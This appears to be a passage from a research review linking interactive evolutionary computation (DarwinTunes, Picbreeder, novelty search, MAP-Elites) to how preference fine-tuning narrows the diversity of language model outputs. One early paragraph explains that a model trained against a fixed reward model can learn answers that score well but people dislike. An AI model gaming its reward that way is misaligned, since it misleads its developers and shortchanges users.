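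Predictors had mixed results with real people. One program sorted the candidates by predicted score, so the user mainly had to compare neighbours. The predictions were good in simulation, but the program's users weren't significantly less tired. Another group tried to train a neural network to remove unmusical melodies before anyone heard them, and found this very hard.

*Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* compares several ways to predict a user's scores in an engineering task, the design of a vibrating part for a micromachine. A method with four simple rules predicted the score correctly 77% of the time on average, equivalent to saving 51% of the user's effort. Four machine-learning methods did well in validation tests but worse on user data, because people's scoring varied so much.

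Quiroz and colleagues describe a system that makes up for a shortage of data by starting each new user with a predictor trained on someone else. It picks the predictor that best matches the new user's choices so far. This speeds up the early generations when the two people have similar tastes, but can hinder the search when they don't.

A reward model does much the same job in preference fine-tuning. It too is trained on some people's choices, then used to fine-tune a model for other people.

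The comparison fails on how mistakes are corrected. In an IEC session, the user sees the candidates the predictor rated highest in the next round and can reject them. During reinforcement learning, developers can train a language model against a fixed reward model for many steps with no person checking, so it can learn to produce answers that score well but that people would dislike. Developers use a KL penalty to limit this. The effects of the reward model's mistakes also remain in the language model after training, whereas a predictor's mistakes last only for the session.

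IEC predictors and reward models also learn from different data. IEC predictors often learn from scores, and Takagi treats changes in how people use the scale between generations as noise that makes learning harder. Such changes matter much less for reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. This may partly explain why Ouyang's reward models were only about three percentage points less accurate on new contractors, though the contractors' shared instructions may also have helped. The poor results of some IEC predictors are therefore weak evidence that reward models fail in the same way.

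### Users who change their minds

A search that settles early is a bigger problem if the user's goal changes during the session. Quiroz and colleagues see such changes as a benefit of interactive evolution, because people understand the problem better after looking at many solutions and may revise what they first asked for.

Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024) call this preference drift in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*. They use the term for any change in the user's priorities during a run, whether or not it lasts. They work on problems in which each candidate has several measurable properties, such as cost and completion time. The user ranks a few candidates without saying which properties matter, so the program has to infer which ones do.

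They simulated the user. A formula ranked five candidates at each of nine interactions, and at first only two of the 4, 10 or 20 properties counted. At the third interaction, the researchers changed the formula by mixing properties that counted with properties that didn't:

new value = (1 − γ) × old property + γ × other property.

When γ is 0, nothing changes, and when it is 1, the two properties swap roles. With γ = 0.25, the old property keeps three quarters of its influence and the other gets the remaining quarter.

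After each ranking, the program estimates which properties explain it. If one of these is a property it wasn't already optimising, it treats this as a change in the user's priorities and discards all the earlier rankings. Shavarani and colleagues compared this rule with keeping every ranking and with using only the latest one. Discarding old rankings after an apparent change gave the best final solutions, and was most useful when the changes were large. Using only the latest ranking always did worst, presumably because five candidates are very little to learn from.

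The detector responds when a ranking looks different, whatever the cause, so a tired user who ranks carelessly could trigger it as easily as one whose taste has changed. It also seems to have been triggered when nothing had changed (γ = 0). In that case, the rule with the detector still performed differently from the rule that keeps everything, and the two are identical unless the detector finds a change.

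Earlier systems handled changes in a user's preferences by giving old answers less weight or by keeping more variety in the population. Another system kept an archive of past solutions so the search could return to one that suited the user's new priorities. An archive reduces the risk of converging early, because candidates that no longer appear on the screen can still be recovered.

Shavarani and colleagues say people commonly adjust their preferences, but their experiments can't show how often this happens or how long the changes last, because they used a formula in place of a human user. Evidence from real people comes from psychologists' experiments on choice and liking.

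### DarwinTunes

Fatigue matters less when many people share the work, either by continuing from one another's results or by rating a common population. *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) reports the results of DarwinTunes, a website where the public bred short loops of music by rating a common population.

According to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, each loop was a piece of computer code, and the population stayed at 100. Listeners rated loops on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". Inside Science reports that each time listeners had rated 20 loops, the program removed the bottom 10 and paired the top 10 at random. Each pair's offspring combined code from both parents, with some random mutations, and the program then removed the parents too.

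Over 2,513 generations, the program created 50,480 loops and 6,931 listeners gave 85,533 ratings. Listeners averaged only about 12 ratings each, so fatigue was probably a minor factor. There were also fewer than two ratings per loop on average, so whether a loop survived could depend on one person's opinion.

The loops gradually came to sound like electronic dance music. Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, thought the site might have attracted people who already liked that style. After about 2,500 generations, listeners rated loops from different generations side by side, which avoids the shifting scale that Takagi described. Average appeal had risen quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off.

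The researchers also used music-analysis software to measure how clear the chords were and how complex the rhythms were. Both traits correlated with appeal, and both levelled off at around the same time. The researchers used these two traits to estimate where appeal would peak, and the loops had not reached that point.

### Why the music stopped improving

To find out what had stopped the improvement, MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change. It divides the change in a population's average into two parts:

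change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄.

z is a loop's appeal, or a trait such as chord clarity, and w is the loop's number of offspring, with mean w̄. Δz is the change in z from parent to offspring. The covariance in the first term measures selection and is positive when more appealing loops have more offspring. The second term measures transmission and is negative when offspring are on average worse than their parents.

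Suppose four loops have appeal scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the best two breed to produce four offspring. The population averages 2.5 and the parents average 3.5, so selection adds 1 point. If the offspring are as good as their parents, the new average is 3.5. But if breeding lowers the average by a point, it returns to 2.5, and the offspring could even have the same scores as the previous generation.

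Some invented numbers show how different situations can lead to the same result:

| Situation | Selection | Transmission | Change in average appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good loops breed, and offspring are nearly as good | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Good loops breed, but offspring lose the advantage | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| All loops are equally appealing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listeners' choices are random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

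MacCallum and colleagues concluded that DarwinTunes stalled mostly because transmission became less faithful. Offspring had become too different from their parents to keep the qualities listeners liked.

Scientific American gives two likely reasons. Recombination can separate pieces of code that work well together, and pleasing music may have a delicate structure that mutation easily damages. The BEACON Center, a research centre whose member Chris Adami wrote a commentary on the experiment, favours recombination. Clear chords and complex rhythms tended to occur together in the loops, and breeding probably split them up. Either reason would explain why the problem grew with time, because a random change does more harm to a good loop than to one that is already unpleasant.

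The analysis gives a reason to doubt that the loops had run out of useful variety. When average appeal stops changing, the effects of selection and transmission must cancel out. If transmission was making offspring worse, selection must still have been making them better, so loops still differed in appeal and listeners still preferred some to others. Ferbach's retraining rule, by contrast, assumes perfect learning, so transmission doesn't lower reward, and average reward can stop rising only when outputs no longer vary in reward.

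However, loops can differ in appeal without differing in style. Among a hundred versions of one dance tune, for example, listeners could still prefer the ones that mutation hadn't spoiled. So neither the plateau nor the Price equation shows whether the loops stayed musically diverse.

The plateau is no evidence that listeners' taste had narrowed. The researchers collected the side-by-side ratings at the end of the run, so they measure what an audience liked at that time, not whether anyone's taste had changed. A flat curve of user ratings for a chatbot would be just as ambiguous.

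MacCallum later told Science News, in *The descent of music*, that the team was trying stricter sources of variation and hoped to attract millions of users, which might bring "a leap to a new plateau". If better breeding rules made the music start improving again with the same listeners, that would be strong evidence that the listeners' taste had not been holding it back.

In a published reply, Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) called for research on how much people shape culture by transforming it and how much by selecting from it. DarwinTunes listeners could only select, and the program changed the tunes at random. A musician who half remembers a tune may fill the gap with something that sounds better, so passing a tune on can make it more appealing. Preference fine-tuning may fall between these two cases, since a trained network fills gaps with patterns it has learned.

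In *µTunes*, Sidorov, Hawkins and colleagues (2014) ran a similar experiment with simpler music and measured how its variety changed. Website visitors heard two melodies and picked one. In each generation, the top 20 of 100 melodies bred, and their offspring replaced the bottom 20. About 7,000 choices produced 45 generations. In a control run from the same starting melodies, coin flips replaced the visitors' choices. The control was useful because a defect in the breeding rule made rhythms more varied even without selection.

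Compared with the control, the visitors' melodies became simpler: the sequence of intervals became more predictable, the melodies changed direction less often, and harmonious intervals became more common. Rhythms became more varied, by more than the defect could explain. The population spread from a single cluster into several stable groups of dissimilar melodies. Sidorov and colleagues compare these groups to new species, but caution that studying the effect accurately would take a larger experiment.

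## How did interactive evolution keep its results varied?

On DarwinTunes, nobody could breed from a loop of music once the program had removed it. Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures that opened in August 2007, kept every picture its users published and let anyone continue from any of them. Researchers have also developed search algorithms designed to keep unusual candidates, and have tried combining these algorithms with human choice.

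### Picbreeder

A Picbreeder user sees 15 pictures and selects one or more as parents, and the program fills the screen with their mutated offspring. The user repeats this for as many generations as they like, then publishes one picture. Other users can branch from it by starting their own session from a copy. The original and every branch stay on the site.

*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) presents branching as a remedy for fatigue, because the next user can start where the last one stopped. In one example, a landscape took 40 generations to evolve from scratch. Branching from it produced a different landscape in only 14, because the new picture inherited the shoreline and skyline.

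Branching also means that users don't have to agree. On Picbreeder, two people who want different things from the same picture can each make their own branch. In the Living Image Project, an earlier website, visitors voted on a single shared population, so the votes of people with different aims could cancel out. The project completed only 25 generations in 14 months, with 8,346 votes.

A small neural network draws each picture. It takes a point's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the point's colour. The network combines simple mathematical functions, such as sine waves, which produce repetition, and bell curves, which produce symmetry. The first networks are tiny, and mutations add nodes and connections over generations, so the pictures can become more complex.

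By August 2010, the site had over 7,500 published pictures. The average picture had evolved for about 20 generations in its own session and 151 in total, counting the sessions of all its ancestors. Secretan and colleagues call a picture top-rated if it has at least three ratings that average 3 or more. Of the 763 top-rated pictures, only 15 (1.97%) had taken 20 generations or fewer in total. One person usually stops after about 20 generations, so users working alone would probably not have reached the other top-rated pictures. However, a picture's total number of generations was only weakly correlated with its average rating (0.09).

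### Where the popular pictures came from

Most top-rated pictures did not have top-rated parents, which is a reason to keep lower-rated pictures too. Top-rated pictures did have more top-rated children on average, 0.37 compared with 0.09 for all pictures.

Both can be true because lower-rated pictures outnumbered top-rated ones by almost nine to one. A top-rated picture was more likely than a lower-rated one to be the parent of a top-rated picture, but there were far fewer of them. Multiplying 763 by 0.37 gives about 280 top-rated pictures with a top-rated parent. Multiplying 7,500 by 0.09 gives about 675 top-rated pictures with any parent. So roughly 390, about half of all the top-rated pictures, had parents outside the category, and the remaining 90 or so were started from scratch.

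If the site had kept only its winners, it would have lost the parents of about half its most popular pictures. The loss could have been smaller, because users would have bred other pictures instead, and some of those might have become popular too. In Ferbach's retraining loop, nobody can go back to the outputs that people didn't pick.

Exposure may also explain much of the winners' advantage as parents. Picbreeder's front page displayed top-rated pictures, and an average of 1.09 users branched from each of them, compared with 0.27 for the average picture. This ratio of about four to one is the same as the one for top-rated children. The front page also showed eight random pictures each time it loaded, which gave users some chance of finding unpopular ones they liked.

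### The Skull experiment

Picbreeder users evolved one of the site's best-known pictures, a grey skull, in 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a computer could evolve the same picture when given it as a target. They kept Picbreeder's algorithm and encoding but replaced the human chooser with a formula that scored each candidate's resemblance to the target by comparing the brightness of each pixel and the differences between neighbouring pixels. They also raised the population from 15 to 150 and gave each run up to 30,000 generations.

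They ran the search 20 times for each of six pictures:

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

A failed search for the Skull went through about 4.5 million candidate pictures. The 2011 Picbreeder paper puts the whole site's output at a little over 140,000 generations. At 15 pictures per generation, that is about 2.1 million pictures, so one failed search went through about twice as many as all of Picbreeder's users needed to build their collection.

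The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers chose the Skull as a target after it had appeared. Nobody knows how often Picbreeder would produce a skull if it started again, and Woolley and Stanley say that re-evolving the Skull from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. They argue that Picbreeder's achievement was to keep producing interesting pictures, including a dolphin, a car and a penguin, and that it shouldn't be judged on whether it can repeat any one of them.

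On that reading, the experiment shows that finding one particular picture is much harder than finding some good picture.

Another objection is that the formula may have measured resemblance poorly. Woolley and Stanley tested this by giving the search the correct network structure for the Simple picture, leaving only five connection weights to adjust. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. They argue that a better formula would have made the results worse, because the pictures that lead to a skull don't look like one.

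### Deception and stepping stones

Researchers call a search problem deceptive when the score meant to guide the search toward the goal leads it away instead. The intermediate results a search has to pass through are its stepping stones. If they score badly, the search discards them and never reaches the results they would have led to.

One user reached the Eye in 12 generations. For about the first seven, the pictures looked nothing like an eye, but the user kept them because they were appealing in themselves. The one successful automated run took 4,840 generations and went through pictures that did resemble the target. It improved the resemblance piece by piece, and the resulting network had 24 connections, compared with 16 in the original.

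In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley describes branching from another user's alien face, hoping for more alien faces. In the offspring, the eyes moved down and turned into wheels, and the picture became a car. Someone looking for a car would have had no reason to choose the face, and Stanley would not have evolved the face without the other user. A person whose taste seems odd can therefore help people who don't share it, if the system keeps what that person chose.

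Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can reproduce the Skull when given it as a target. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They first had to rearrange the evolved network into regular layers, because gradient descent failed on the original structure. So the 2011 result applies to evolutionary search guided by resemblance, not to all methods.

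The two skulls looked the same, but the networks that produced them were very different. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes in the trained copy only distorted the picture. Mutation makes changes of this kind, so the evolved network can have many recognisable skulls as offspring. Most offspring of the copy would be damaged, much as DarwinTunes' offspring lost the qualities that listeners liked.

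### Novelty search

If resemblance to the goal is misleading, a search can ignore the goal altogether. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested on simulated robots, rewards candidates for differing from those already found. The researcher first decides how to describe what a candidate does. For a robot in a maze, the description can simply be the place where it stops. The novelty of a candidate x is then its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

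ρ(x) = (1/k) × (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)).

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. The neighbours can include earlier candidates kept in an archive, which makes the search less likely to return to places it has already been.

Suppose three robots have stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor, and k is 2. The scores of the next four robots, if the program adds each one to the archive, are:

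| Stopping place | Distances to two nearest neighbours | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 m | 6 and 6.5 | 6.25 |
| 10 m | 1 and 7 | 4 |
| 9.5 m | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

In novelty search, an output loses its advantage as it becomes common, so the reward for reaching the far end shrinks as more robots get there. In the retraining loop, by contrast, a popular output's advantage compounds from round to round.

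The mazes in these experiments have dead ends close to the goal. When robots are scored on how close they get to the goal, evolution tends to get stuck in these dead ends, because a robot has to move away from the goal to get out. Novelty search ignores closeness and rewards robots for stopping somewhere new, so once several have stopped in a dead end, others get little reward for stopping there. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better than search by objective, both in mazes and in teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

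Novelty search is less useful when there are too many ways for results to differ. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) points out that in a large space it can mostly explore regions that will never lead to anything useful. For example, almost all possible pictures are meaningless noise, and a program can keep finding new kinds of noise indefinitely. A person can see at a glance that the noise isn't worth pursuing.

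### Novelty search with a human chooser

Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, had a person judge which robots were promising and used novelty search to find alternatives. The user sees 12 robots' paths through a maze, selects some, and presses one of three buttons. "Step" breeds an ordinary new generation. "Novelty" runs a novelty search from the selected robots until it has found enough new behaviours to fill the screen. "Optimize" runs a conventional search for robots that get closer to the goal.

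Six people who already knew about evolutionary algorithms each evolved five solutions to a medium maze and five to a hard one, making 30 solutions per maze. Woolley and Stanley counted how many robots each method had to test, on average, before one reached the goal:

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Score for closeness to the goal | 55,066 | Only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
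| Score for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Person with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |

The users made about 30 choices per solution and needed five to seven minutes on average. They pressed "Novelty" for 48% of their choices in the medium maze and 59% in the hard one.

The users had an obvious advantage, because they could see the whole maze from above. The third row of the table is a control for this. Woolley and Stanley placed waypoints along the correct route and scored each robot by

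f = n + (1 − d),

where n is the number of waypoints reached and d is the remaining fraction of the distance to the next one. A robot that has passed three waypoints and has 40% of the next stretch left scores 3.6. This score removes the attraction of the dead ends, but the search still needed over three times as many tests as the users did.

So knowing the route doesn't explain the whole difference. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people also notice subtler signs, such as a robot that makes pointless loops and is unlikely to improve. But a person who can see the maze may also use the route more flexibly than the control, which uses it in only one way. Every user in the experiment could see the maze and worked with novelty search, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the maze from that of novelty search.

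It also measured speed but not the variety of the solutions. The maps of where robots stopped suggest that users narrowed the search considerably. Far fewer robots stopped in dead ends than with novelty search, and many clustered around important junctions. Novelty search then supplied new alternatives there. This combination works well for someone with a definite goal, but it doesn't preserve everything the user rejects.

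### Quality diversity

Novelty search selects candidates for being different, even if they are useless. Quality diversity also selects for quality, but compares each candidate only with similar ones. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (Cully and Demiris, 2017) describes the aim as a large collection of diverse, high-performing solutions.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced the best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites. The researcher chooses a few features and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. The program then repeatedly picks a stored candidate at random, mutates it and works out which cell the offspring belongs to. It stores the offspring there if the cell is empty, and otherwise keeps only the better of the offspring and the existing candidate.

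Suppose a grid for chairs has one cell for low chairs and one for tall chairs, and the low cell holds a chair that scores 0.9. The search discards a new low chair that scores 0.8 but keeps a tall chair that scores 0.4, because the tall cell is empty. An ordinary search for the best chair would be more likely to keep the low chair that scores 0.8. The tall chair can then produce offspring, some of which may be better tall chairs or good low chairs.

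Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, proposed that quality diversity helps with hard targets because it keeps stepping stones that a search for the best score would discard. However, *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023) objects that most studies compare quality diversity with single-objective search. Few compare it with methods that pursue several objectives at once, which may also keep useful stepping stones. The evidence that quality diversity beats single-objective search is therefore stronger than the evidence that its grid is necessary.

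### Letting a user steer the grid

In *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*, Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023) adapted MAP-Elites to use a person's choices. Their program designs apartment floor plans and sorts them into a 64 × 64 grid by how compact the rooms are and how close the corners are to right angles. The user sees four plans from a window of 9 × 9 cells, about 2% of the grid, and picks one. The window moves to the chosen plan, and the program breeds 10,000 offspring from plans inside the window before showing four more. Offspring can land anywhere in the grid, and plans outside the window stay where they are.

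This reduces the user's work without throwing away the alternatives, and it lets the program choose which ones to show. Taking one plan from each corner of the window gave the most varied set of four, while taking a typical plan from each of four clusters gave better plans but less variety.

Sfikas and colleagues tested the program on 12 artificial users whose tastes were set by formulas. After ten selections, ordinary MAP-Elites had filled more of the grid than the interactive version in all 12 cases. With the corner method, the plans in the interactive version's grid matched the user's taste better on average, also in all 12 cases. Steering therefore still reduces variety, because it slows the discovery of new kinds of plan, but it doesn't delete old ones.

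Four of the artificial users changed their taste after five selections. One, which had preferred compact rooms, reversed its taste completely. The window then had to travel back across the grid. After five more selections, the program had nearly caught up with the unguided search, which it eventually overtook. These results are encouraging, but all the formulas used the same two features as the grid. A real user who cared mainly about something else, such as the view from the kitchen, would get much less help from the program.

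### Who and what made Picbreeder varied?

Picbreeder's variety could come from its archive, its encoding or its users. A replication, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), helps to separate their effects. It rebuilt the site and replaced the users with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. In each session, the model chose what to branch from, selected parents for 20 generations and published a picture. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions. In another condition, the program made all these choices at random.

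To measure variety, the researchers converted the pictures to embeddings and picked 100 that were as far apart as possible. They then found the smallest radius at which circles around those 100 would cover the whole collection. A larger radius means a more spread-out collection. They did this for the pictures themselves and for short captions describing them:

| Who chose | Spread of pictures | Spread of captions |
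|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| The model | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model with 1,000 personas | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Picbreeder's users | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Random choice did about as well as the model, so a good part of the measured spread must come from the encoding. Almost any small network of this kind draws some structured pattern, and different networks draw different ones. An encoding can also restrict variety, no matter who chooses. Pfeiffer, an earlier website, could only draw snowflakes, even though it processed over 68,000 inputs from users around the world.

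The encoding doesn't explain everything, because random choice rarely produces a recognisable picture. Secretan and colleagues bred pictures by random selection for about as long as users did, and none looked familiar. Earle and colleagues found that random choice came less close to depicting 1,824 common objects than everything else they tested, except one badly performing version of the model. People seem to have contributed recognisable subjects more than visual variety.

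The replication also shows that an archive isn't enough to keep new work varied. Keeping every picture preserves existing variety, but the choosers have to make use of it. The model could branch from any picture in a sample of 100 from the archive, just as people could browse the site, but it kept returning to the same ones. Its collections contained dozens of trivial variations on a few fox-like and fishbone-like shapes, and Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse.

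Giving the model different personalities helped when there were enough of them. With ten, each personality tended to stay in its own part of the archive. One, instructed to look for the colour of terracotta clay, published many almost identical reddish squares. With 1,000, a personality seldom found its own earlier work among the 100 pictures on display, so it probably had to start from something less familiar. Variety rose, though 10 to 20% of the pictures were now uninterpretable patterns that the measure counted as highly diverse.

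The variety that users contributed to Picbreeder came from fewer people than the site's size suggests. The ten users who published the most, about 2% of those registered, produced over half of the top-rated pictures. One person published more than 2,500 pictures, about a third of the collection. The median user influenced no other users through branching. Picbreeder shows that a few enthusiasts with different interests can build a varied collection if nobody overrules them, but it is much weaker evidence of what thousands of casual users would do.

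### Different by what measure?

Every method that rewards difference needs someone to choose how to measure it. In the maze experiments, two robots that stop in the same place count as identical even if they took different routes. In the floor-plan grid, two apartments with equally compact rooms and equally square corners compete for one cell, even if one has its bedrooms on the opposite side. Variety in features the measure leaves out can disappear without affecting the score.

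*Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (Hall and Yaman, 2024) describes a system that replaces near-duplicates with random new pictures. The system generates each picture from a list of 100 numbers, and five people rate the 15 pictures in each generation. The program adds up the differences between two pictures' numbers and replaces one of the pictures if the total is below 25. Two random lists typically differ by about 113, so the rule removes only very similar pictures. A higher threshold would keep the pictures more varied but would also remove more of the offspring that resemble what people liked.

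Picbreeder did not need such a measure, because it kept everything and let users decide what was different enough to be interesting. The variety of its archive therefore depends more heavily on users' tastes staying broad. These studies did not measure whether they did, and the site's ratings can't be used to find out, because different people rated different pictures at different times. The archive could stay varied even if each user came to like a narrower range of pictures, as long as they didn't all come to like the same ones.

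## Does preference fine-tuning narrow what language and image models produce?

Fine-tuned language models usually give less varied answers than their base models. Preference training causes some of this loss of variety, but in several recent models more of it occurred one stage earlier, when the model learned to imitate example answers.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made an early comparison of the training stages. They trained LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to summarise Reddit posts. One version was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Another was first trained the same way, then with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

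The preference-trained version's summaries of any one post were much more alike, as measured by both wording and embedding distance. A third measure, based on how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. When the researchers compared one summary of each post across posts, the preference-trained version was only slightly less varied, but even a small drop suggests that it wrote about different posts in a more uniform way.

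Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model to select the best of 16 summaries from the supervised version for each post. On the wording and embedding measures, the selected summaries were at least as varied across posts as the supervised version's ordinary summaries. The reward model's scoring therefore can't fully explain the drop in variety across posts, and reinforcement learning itself must cause some of it.

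These results come from summarization tasks. In initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected their measures were the reason, because the measures suit short texts and preference-trained models tend to write longer ones.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Kirk and colleagues compared two fine-tuned versions with each other, not with the base model, so their experiment couldn't show how much variety supervised training had already removed. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this with Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage.

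The researchers followed three training routes from the same base model. In the Think route, the model first imitates about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. The Instruct route starts from the model produced by that first stage and trains it on about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources. Both routes continue with DPO and then with reinforcement learning based on automatic checks. The RL-Zero route goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

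Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, code, mathematics and stories. This table gives the average embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's:

| Route | Change in supervised stage | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
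| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed little variety in the Think route, where there was little left to remove. In the Instruct route, the supervised stage had restored some of what Think had lost, and DPO then removed more than a third of the variety that remained. How much preference training narrows a model therefore depends on how varied it was beforehand.

By the end of either route, 16 answers to a prompt were equivalent to about 1.8 distinct answers, compared with 3.4 for the base model. The wording often stayed varied. In story writing, Think's wording-diversity score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so measuring wording alone would have suggested that diversity increased.

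These figures don't isolate the effect of human choice, because some of the comparisons used for DPO in the Instruct route came from GPT models rather than people.

### Different models, same answers

If each model narrowed towards different answers, people could still find variety by using several models. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested how much models agree by giving 105 of them 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt eight times. Because the answers were single words, Parikh could count exact matches without using embeddings.

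In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When the prompt was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

People also have favourite answers, so Parikh compared the models with published data on the first example people think of in 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of people's. Only 31% of people named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but it appeared in 3 of 828 model answers.

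Each model had eight answers and each person only one, which could distort the comparison. Parikh therefore also gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with full human data. By that count, models gave 2.2 effectively different answers and people gave 8.9. The people were American undergraduates around 2004, and a broader population would probably have varied more. The students varied less than the models when naming a country, because 66% of them named their own.

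The census also gives some evidence that training after the base model matters. Parikh scored each model by how unexpected its answers were, given all the other models' answers. Each extra bit means the answers were half as likely. Models tuned for a persona or by hobbyist communities averaged 2.50 bits, while models from the main American laboratories averaged 1.54. The models in these groups also differ in size and age, but two DeepSeek models built on the same base model make a closer comparison. Version 3.2 scored 3.23 bits and an earlier release scored 1.61. Most of this difference came from version 3.2 sampling more widely, since the gap shrank when Parikh asked both models for their single most likely answers.

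*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) had already reported similarity between models on about 26,000 open-ended requests. According to Parikh's summary, individual models repeated themselves, different models produced very similar outputs, and reward models gave higher scores to the most common outputs. In the selection loop, such a reward model will push the next model further towards what is already common.

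Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute part of this. The original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time will have similar embeddings because both are about time, even if one compares it to a river and the other to a thief. Parikh reports that, under Schaeffer's stricter comparison, 20 to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers passed the original threshold for similarity. Some excess similarity remained, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the "hivemind" is real.

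The census avoids this problem because it compares one-word answers, such as "oak", which either match or don't. It is therefore stronger evidence that models converge, but only on answers of that kind. It can't show whether the models' stories share a plot or a style.

### Supervised or preference training?

Researchers disagree about which stage removes more variety. Slocum and colleagues state in their conference slides that supervised models do not lose variety, citing Kirk and colleagues among others. Karouzos and colleagues, however, found the largest loss in the supervised stage. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, distinguish variety in a model's predictions of the next piece of text from variety in its complete outputs. They found that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently, so the answer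 depends partly on which is measured.

Parikh's results support the view that the supervised stage matters more. He gave the census to copies of three open models saved after each stage and counted how often they gave the answer most common among the 105 models:

| Model | Base | After supervised training | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
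| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Part of the first jump comes from learning to answer questions, since base models only continue a text. To separate out this effect, Parikh looked at the probabilities the base models assigned to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and supervised training didn't raise that share. The training seems to have concentrated the models' output on answers they already ranked highly.

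Preference training can make a popular answer rarer. The base version of OLMo 3.1 never produced "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. After supervised training, it produced the word 14% of the time, but DPO cut this to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%.

The source of the training examples may explain much of the disagreement. Kirk's supervised model imitated summaries by many people, while Think imitated only two other models, which had themselves been fine-tuned. Some of the narrowing that Karouzos and colleagues measured in the supervised stage may therefore come from earlier preference training, which would mean that people's choices can narrow models they have never rated.

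Supervised training on varied human answers can have the opposite effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. Suppose people split 40/30/20/10 over four options in a survey. The chance that two of them agree is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. If a model splits 80/10/10/0, its answers match with probability 0.66. That is 2.2 times the human figure, so the model offers less than half as many effective choices as people do.

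The experiments used four small models already trained to follow instructions. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough training on people's answers, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, where the ratio was based on similarity between programs instead of exact matches, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64, and those below 1 were more varied than human programmers. Training moved the medians towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

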